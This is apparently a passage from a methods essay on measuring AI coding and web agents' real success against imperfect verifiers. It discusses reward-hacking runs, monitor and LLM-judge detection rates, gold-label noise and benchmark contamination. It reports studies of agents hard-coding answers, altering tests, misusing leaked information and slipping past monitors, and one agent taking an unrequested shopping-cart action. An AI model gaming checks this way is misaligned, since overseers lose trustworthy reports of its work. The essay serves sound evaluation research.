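Counting runs in which the agent cheated as successes is like reporting the verifier's approval rate. Counting them as failures is closer to gold success, because the agent did not do the work as intended, but it may underestimate ability if the agent could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them means assuming that the agent would have done as well on those attempts as on the others, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

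The scoring rule matters most on the longest tasks. Here is an invented example with 100 runs of half-hour tasks and 20 runs of 16-hour tasks:

| | Half-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 95 | 5 | |
| Runs with cheating | 2 | 8 | |
| Honest failures | 3 | 7 | |
| Success rate, cheating as failure | 95% | 25% | 6 hours |
| Success rate, cheating discarded | 97% | 42% | 12 hours |
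| Success rate, cheating as success | 97% | 65% | 34 hours |

The time horizons come from plotting the log-odds of success at the two task lengths against the logarithm of task length and drawing a straight line through the points. The rule makes almost no difference on the short tasks, because the agent nearly always succeeds honestly. On the long tasks, eight runs determine whether the success rate is above or below 50%. If it is above 50% even on the longest tasks, the time horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the tested lengths.

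According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is far longer than any of them. Discarding the runs with cheating also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

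An experiment on search and task length should therefore publish the number of runs with cheating at each length and show the results under all three rules. The main rule for the gold success rate should be to count those runs as failures. Otherwise, the estimate on long tasks may come mostly from the approvals that the audit was meant to check.

### Passes reached by luck

An audit can also find weak work in runs where the agent didn't cheat. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its program labels each action as exploring the code, changing it, checking it or organizing the work, then compares the run with a map of other runs that passed the same task. Runs score higher if they take similar steps in a sensible order, and lower if they loop or repeat failed actions.

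Of the passing runs, 122 (10.7%) counted as "Lucky Passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky by this measure.

| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that passed because of gaps in the tests | 41 |
| Short fix that the agent never checked | 19 |
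| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Most of these categories describe how the agent worked, not whether its code is correct. Trial and error can produce a correct fix, and the paper describes the 15 unusual approaches as valid. Only the 41 incomplete fixes, or 3.6% of passing runs, point directly to false positives. That figure is tentative because the program assigned the categories by rule, using signals such as how much of the expected code the agent changed, and nobody checked each fix for correctness.

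The total also depends on the cut-off. Sahoo and colleagues used a separate set of runs to choose the cut-off that best separated passes from failures on one score. They then applied it to a different score that gives every passing run 10 extra points. Another reasonable cut-off could change the 10.7% considerably. The measure is more useful for deciding which passing runs people should read first, since it takes little compute and needs no language model.

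Luck matters for measuring search because an agent that found a fix by trial and error may not find it again. Repeating the task several times would show directly whether it does. If lucky passes are less repeatable than orderly ones, a process score could help predict which successes will recur, but the paper doesn't test that.

### How often auditors are wrong

Language-model judges do well when the cheating is simple and the program is short. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld had several language models review 308 solutions, 12 of which human reviewers had confirmed as reward hacking. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-5 missed none of the hacks and raised one false alarm. On nine problems with ambiguous or faulty tests, it missed two hacks and raised two false alarms, though most of these cases were debatable.

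Hidden tests were less reliable for detecting cheating. Across the three coding agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were heuristics, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other heuristic solutions passed every hidden test. Some agents also hard-coded answers and still failed the visible tests, so an audit of only the passing runs will undercount attempts to cheat.

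This is encouraging evidence for judges, but it comes from small programs and only 12 positive cases. People reviewed the solutions that some detector had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so cheating that every detector missed would not count as an error. The judges also read only the problem and the final code, which is much easier than reading a record of several hundred steps.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld report that on METR's more complex tasks, a GPT-5 monitor had the same miss rate of 16.7% but a false alarm rate of 4.6%. Even at that false alarm rate, most of the monitor's flags would be wrong because cheating was rare. METR found it in only 18 of 789 runs, so the monitor would catch about 15 of those 18 and also flag about 35 honest runs, which means only 30% of its flags would be correct.

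*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on longer records. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 268 records with a reward hack and 249 without, averaging 26 turns. A model wrote the records, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it compared records in groups.

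The paper's introduction describes 63% as the share of hacks that the judge detected, but the paper defines its "Detection Rate" as macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for hacked and honest records. With TRACE's mix of records and a specificity of 98%, a macro F1 of 63% would correspond to a sensitivity of about 36%, and one of 45% to about 13%. So a sensitivity of 63% is probably too high for this benchmark.

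The judges often wrongly accepted a hack if the user in the record had approved the result, or if the agent had been open about the shortcut. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. They were better at noticing altered tests than at noticing misuse of leaked information, which requires understanding what the agent was supposed to know.

The three best models agreed on 91% of the records, so adding more judges may not help much. Comparing records in groups helped more, and the runs in best-of-n form a natural group. But the groups must be the same size at every search budget. If the auditor sees one run at a budget of one and eight runs at a budget of eight, it may find more cheating at the larger budget just because it has more runs to compare.

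There is some evidence that judges that only read the record of a run get worse as runs get longer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) compared ways of judging whether an agent had completed tasks on a desktop computer. One judge read the agent's actions and screenshots. The paper's own system, VAGEN, could also inspect the computer afterwards, for example by opening a file or checking a setting. The record-reading judge agreed with human labels 84.7% of the time, and VAGEN 92.9%. When the agent was allowed more steps, the record-reading judge did significantly worse, while VAGEN's performance stayed stable.

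Part of that decline may have occurred because input limits restricted the record-reading judge to screenshots from the last 15 steps, so it missed more of the longer runs. The experiment also measured whether judges recognized completed tasks, not whether they recognized cheating. Still, any auditor that must shorten or summarize a long record can lose the one step that matters, so letting it inspect the final files and settings is a sensible precaution.

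### Correcting the flag rate

If the auditor's error rates are known, the experimenter can estimate the true cheating rate. The auditor flags some cheating runs correctly and some honest runs by mistake, so

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Rearranging gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If an auditor flags 14% of runs, about the share of attempts in *SWE-Marathon*, the true rate could be quite different depending on its errors:

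| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 95.4% | 12% |
| 63% | 98% | 20% |
| 40% | 98% | 32% |

The top row uses the error rates of METR's GPT-5 monitor. With a sensitivity of 63%, the calculation is (0.14 − 0.02) ÷ (0.63 − 0.02), or 20%. None of these results is an estimate for *SWE-Marathon* itself, because nobody measured its judge's errors.

A flat flag rate can therefore hide an increase in cheating. Suppose the auditor flags 14% of runs on both short and long tasks, with a specificity of 98% on both, but its sensitivity is 63% on the short tasks and 40% on the long ones. The true cheating rate would then be 20% on short tasks and 32% on long ones. The flag rate can also rise when cheating has not, because longer records contain more innocent actions that look suspicious, such as opening a test file to see how it works. If 10% of runs involve cheating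 at both lengths and sensitivity stays at 63%, a fall in specificity from 98% to 90% would raise the flag rate from 8% to 15%.

The experimenter therefore has to measure the auditor's errors separately at each task length, and ideally at each search budget. The most direct way is to have people review both flagged and unflagged runs, but this needs many reviews where cheating is rare. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers another source of known cases by building shortcuts into environments so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent used them. The auditor can then read those runs without being told the answer, and the experimenter can compare its verdicts with the program's. Planted shortcuts may be easier to recognize than ones an agent invents, so this test could overstate the auditor's sensitivity.

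Correcting an estimate of precision among approved outputs requires the auditor's error rates on approved runs specifically. Bypasses that got past the verifier may be subtler than those it caught, so an auditor that reliably finds the caught ones could still miss many of the others.

The correction is also only as precise as the error rates it uses. If an auditor finds 20 of 50 known cases of cheating on long tasks, its estimated sensitivity is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. If it flags 14% of runs and its specificity is exactly 98%, the true cheating rate could be anywhere from 23% to 49%.

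## Obtaining gold labels that can be trusted

Measuring an auditor's errors requires human verdicts, which can also be wrong. It is often hard to tell whether an agent succeeded, even with the whole record.

One reason is that most requests leave something out. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who asks where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place. It isn't clear whether an answer that omits the secondary venue in Mexico City is good enough. Another user asks for a restaurant table through Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable. Most people would probably be happy with that, but some would have had a reason for naming Resy.

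Unrequested side effects are also easy to miss. One agent, asked to compare two shops' delivery options for a coolant sensor, also put the sensor in the shopping cart, which nobody would notice from its answer. A checklist written in advance can't list every unwanted action, so Rosset and colleagues' verifier checks for side effects separately.

A gold label can also record either the outcome, meaning whether the user got what they asked for, or the process, meaning how well the agent worked. An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The choice of label can determine whether there is a gap between the verifier's score and the gold label. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the benchmark's own verifier gave GPT-5 a success rate of 62.5%, while Rosset and colleagues' stricter automatic verifier gave it 63.5% on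 process and 39.9% on outcome. The gap is therefore −1 point using the process label and 23 points using the outcome label. For most purposes the outcome is the right gold label, because a user who didn't get a booking is no better off if the agent worked well.

Finally, review takes longer as the work grows. If a reviewer reads 400 lines of code an hour, a 17-line bug fix takes about three minutes and a 50,000-line program takes 125 hours. It costs even more to have people do the tasks themselves so that reviewers have a known good result for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

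### What maintainers accept

For small bug fixes, a project's maintainers are good judges because they decide every day which code changes to merge into the official version. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three projects that supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

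The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, without knowing who or what had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR asked them to overlook missing tests and, because they couldn't run the project's automatic checks, told them the patches had passed an automated grader. Both departures from normal practice probably made them more lenient.

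METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a single maintainer's verdict is a noisy gold label. Most of the rejected patches must have been close, though, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

To allow for this noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because the human patches pass all the tests. The tests' success rate was 34.9 points above the maintainers' before the adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, the two differences imply roughly these averages:

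| | Passes the tests | Maintainer would merge | Adjusted merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Even after the adjustment, over 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. In its summary, METR rounds this to "roughly half". The agents never saw the tests, so this gap arose without any search or revision against them. An agent that used the tests to choose among candidate patches could show a larger gap.

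Dividing by 68% fully corrects for maintainers' errors only if they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, about 51% of the passing patches would be mergeable, instead of 58%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, which alone would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty.

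The tests could also have rejected good patches. METR assumes in its main analysis that they never did, and it included the 31 failing patches to check this. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of those tasks (3.7%). Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. With so few tasks, though, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

The share of the 24-point gap that counts as verifier error depends on what the gold label is for. Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer has good reason to reject both kinds. Someone who only wants to know whether the tests catch broken code should count only the functional failures, which would give a smaller gap.

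METR doesn't conclude from these results that agents are unable to write mergeable code. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after review, and better prompting might fix many of the style problems. METR also doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It has only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), and among models that were the best available at release the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

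### When human labels are wrong

Each patch in METR's study had only one reviewer, so it can't show how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch. Rosset and colleagues had at least two outside annotators judge each of 106 runs by Fara-7B, an agent that operates a web browser. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs and the process in 29.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.57 for outcome labels and 0.45 for process labels. When the process labels came from the annotators' checklist scores, with 0.8 or more counting as success, kappa fell to 0.36, because two similar scores can land on opposite sides of the cut-off. The lower agreement on process labels is another reason to prefer outcome labels as gold.

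The annotators then saw the automatic verifier's verdict and reasoning, and changed 16.6% of their outcome labels. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator was inclined to trust the result because the agent had set the right filters, until the verifier's output identified a cheaper car in the filtered list.

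Many of these changes look like real corrections, which means the original labels overstated success. But labels made with the verifier's help are a poor basis for measuring that verifier's errors. Before the annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they agreed with the verifier less than with each other. Afterward, their kappa with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and some of that increase could be due to deference.

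An experimenter can get most of the benefit without this problem by asking a new reviewer a narrow factual question, such as whether the filtered list shows a cheaper car. The reviewer doesn't need to know that the question came from a verifier's objection. Some questions should be based on objections known to be false, to check that reviewers aren't agreeing with whatever they are asked.

Even carefully made published labels can have the same faults. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, and its annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues randomly sampled 30 runs that those annotators had marked as successful and that had finished within the step limit. Their own expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress with a mobile screenshot.

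Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 27%, but it is the share of approved runs that were wrong. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 46%. The expert also applied Rosset and colleagues' guidelines instead of the benchmark's, so some of the 8 may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. The recheck covered only runs labeled as successes, so it couldn't find runs that the original annotators had wrongly failed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat high agreement as accuracy, since two annotators can overlook the same detail.

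### Defective tests and tasks without tests

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. METR found only one such task in 27. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had repeatedly failed, where faulty tests are most likely. A test that requires a particular function name also doesn't reject every correct patch, since some agents will happen to choose that name.

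Both kinds of error can be common in the same benchmark. They partly cancel in the gap, which is a reason to report precision among approved outputs as well.

The benchmark was built in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500. The later audit still found many defects, partly because it focused on tasks that a strong model kept failing. Experimenters can check their own gold labels the same way. They should also review successes by agents that normally fail such tasks, because reviewing only failures finds only the errors that make agents look worse.

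OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming. When that happens, the test suite loses its value as a gold label even if the tests stay the same.

Some work has no suitable tests. METR added tasks of this kind in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Staff did not consider any of the designs useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these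 tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Those two results can both be true if work could pass review without being useful, so anyone using such labels has to say exactly what the reviewers were deciding. The reviewers in this method are people who would use the work, which helps because they know what they wanted, but their standards can shift as they see better work. To measure a trend, the experimenter could mix old designs with new ones and have the same people score them all without knowing the dates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

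### Getting the most from a few expert labels

Suppose a proxy verifier has approved 2,000 runs, and the budget allows expert review of 200. A cheap automatic screen flags 300 of the runs as suspicious. The experts review a random 100 from each group:

| | Approved runs | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 70 | 210 |
| Not flagged | 1,700 | 100 | 8 | 136 |
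| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 78 | 346 |

An estimated 346 of the 2,000 approved runs, or 17.3%, are wrong, so precision among approved runs is 82.7%. Pooling the reviews and reporting 78 out of 200, or 39%, would greatly overstate the error rate, because the experts reviewed a third of the flagged runs but only one in 17 of the others.

For a group that makes up a share W of the runs, with n reviews and a share p found wrong, the contribution to the variance is

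W² · p(1 − p) ÷ n.

The flagged group contributes 0.15² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100, or 0.000047, to the variance. The unflagged group contributes 0.85² × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100, or 0.00053, which is 92% of the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum, or 2.4 percentage points. The unflagged group's 8% error rate is based on only 8 wrong runs, each of which represents 17 unflagged runs.

Splitting the reviews equally therefore gains very little over a simple random sample of 200 runs, which would have a standard error of 2.7 points. The best split gives each group reviews in proportion to W · √(p(1 − p)), which here is about 46 flagged runs and 154 unflagged ones. That lowers the standard error to 2.1 points, which would take about 320 reviews to match if the runs were chosen at random. The error rates aren't known in advance, but a pilot of 20 or 30 reviews per group is enough to set a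 reasonable split.

Comparing two search budgets requires a sample at each. If each sample has a standard error of 2.4 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.4, so the experiment could easily miss a real change of 5 points. Testing whether search does more harm on long tasks than on short ones requires four such samples, which raises the standard error to 4.8 points. An experimenter with 800 expert reviews could therefore expect to detect only a large interaction, perhaps 10 points or more.

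These calculations assume that the experts are always right. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct runs, most of the 8 errors in the unflagged sample are probably the experts' mistakes, and the corrected estimate is 12.9% instead of 17.3%. Extra reviews would not reveal this problem, but including runs already known to be correct would, as METR's 47 human patches did. It is also better to ask experts whether the code does what the task requires than whether they would merge it, because reviewers who reject a third of good work can't measure an error rate of 8%.

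If the aim is to estimate the gap, the runs that the verifier rejected form a third group, which is sampled and weighted separately. METR used this structure in its study, reviewing every passing patch and a small sample of the failing ones.

### What reuse does to gold labels

Experimenters often let gold labels into the search without noticing, by using the same labels to choose between versions of their system.

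Suppose a team tries 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 60%, and scores every version on 100 gold-labeled tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, and the team will report a 9-point improvement that disappears on new tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the best score would average about 63%. If all the versions attempt the same tasks, their errors will tend to be correlated and the inflation will be smaller. The inflation has the same cause as in best-of-n, except that the team does the search and the gold labels act as the proxy verifier.

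Rosset and colleagues' lead author improved their verifier through 32 experiments over three weeks, scoring each version on the same 140 human-labeled runs. The final verifier wrongly accepted 1% of failures on those runs, but 8% on the 106 runs labeled by outside annotators. Reusing the 140 runs may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because two older verifiers that nobody had tuned on those runs also did worse on the outside ones. Their rates of wrongly accepting failures rose from 45% to 60% and from 22% to 40%.

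The same verifier's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 when only the randomness of the language models varied. An experimenter who keeps every change that raises kappa by 0.03 will keep many that do nothing.

Testing on new tasks removes score inflation caused by luck, but not bias in the labels. If the annotators tend to give credit to work that looks methodical, a team that tunes against their labels will produce an agent whose work looks methodical. Fresh labels from the same annotators will have the same bias, so the agent will still appear to have improved. To detect this, the team needs different annotators, or annotators who examine different evidence.

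The usual precaution is to divide the gold labels before starting. The team uses one part freely for development and seals the other until it has fixed the agent, the verifier, the search budgets and the analysis. It should count how often anyone looks at results on the sealed part. Once those results influence a decision, that part belongs to the development set, and the next measurement needs new labels. New labels are expensive for long tasks, so the team should reserve the sealed part for the comparisons that matter most.

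Publishing a benchmark has a similar effect even if every team follows these rules, because later models may train on the answers. OpenAI points to GDPval as one alternative, in which domain experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. That reduces exposure, but it brings back the cost of human review and the disagreement between reviewers.

### Errors shared by the proxy and the gold label

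Shared errors are harder to deal with than noise. Suppose the proxy is a language-model judge that is easily impressed by a confident final summary, and the gold labels come from busy experts who read that summary before anything else. As the agent considers more candidates, it submits more work with persuasive summaries. Here are some invented results:

| Candidates | Proxy approves | Gold label accepts | Really correct | Measured gap | True gap |
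|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 60% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 16 | 90% | 70% | 55% | 20 points | 35 points |

The measured gap is too small at both budgets. Worse, the gold success rate rises by 8 points while real success falls by 5, so the experimenter would conclude that more search helps. The experts were nearly accurate on ordinary outputs, so checking their labels on outputs produced without search would have revealed few errors.

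The gold label should rest on evidence that the proxy didn't use. If the proxy reads the code, the gold label can come from running it. If the proxy reads the agent's account of a booking, the reviewer can open the restaurant's booking page. Adding more experts who read the same account won't replace that check. A stronger model that supplies gold labels should also use evidence that the proxy didn't.

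Two reviewers who work separately can give a rough idea of how many wrong runs both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 wrong runs in a sample and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the wrong runs, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. Together they found 46, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that a wrong run one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. Subtle errors are usually hard for both, so the true total is probably higher.

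The most direct check is a more thorough review of a few runs. The experimenter randomly samples outputs that both the proxy and the gold label accepted at the largest search budget, then gives reviewers several times the usual time and the means to run the work and inspect the final state. In the example above, if the gold label never rejects correct work, 21% of the accepted outputs at 16 candidates are wrong, compared with 3% at one candidate. Fifty thorough reviews at each budget would find about 11 errors at 16 candidates and 1 or 2 at one candidate.
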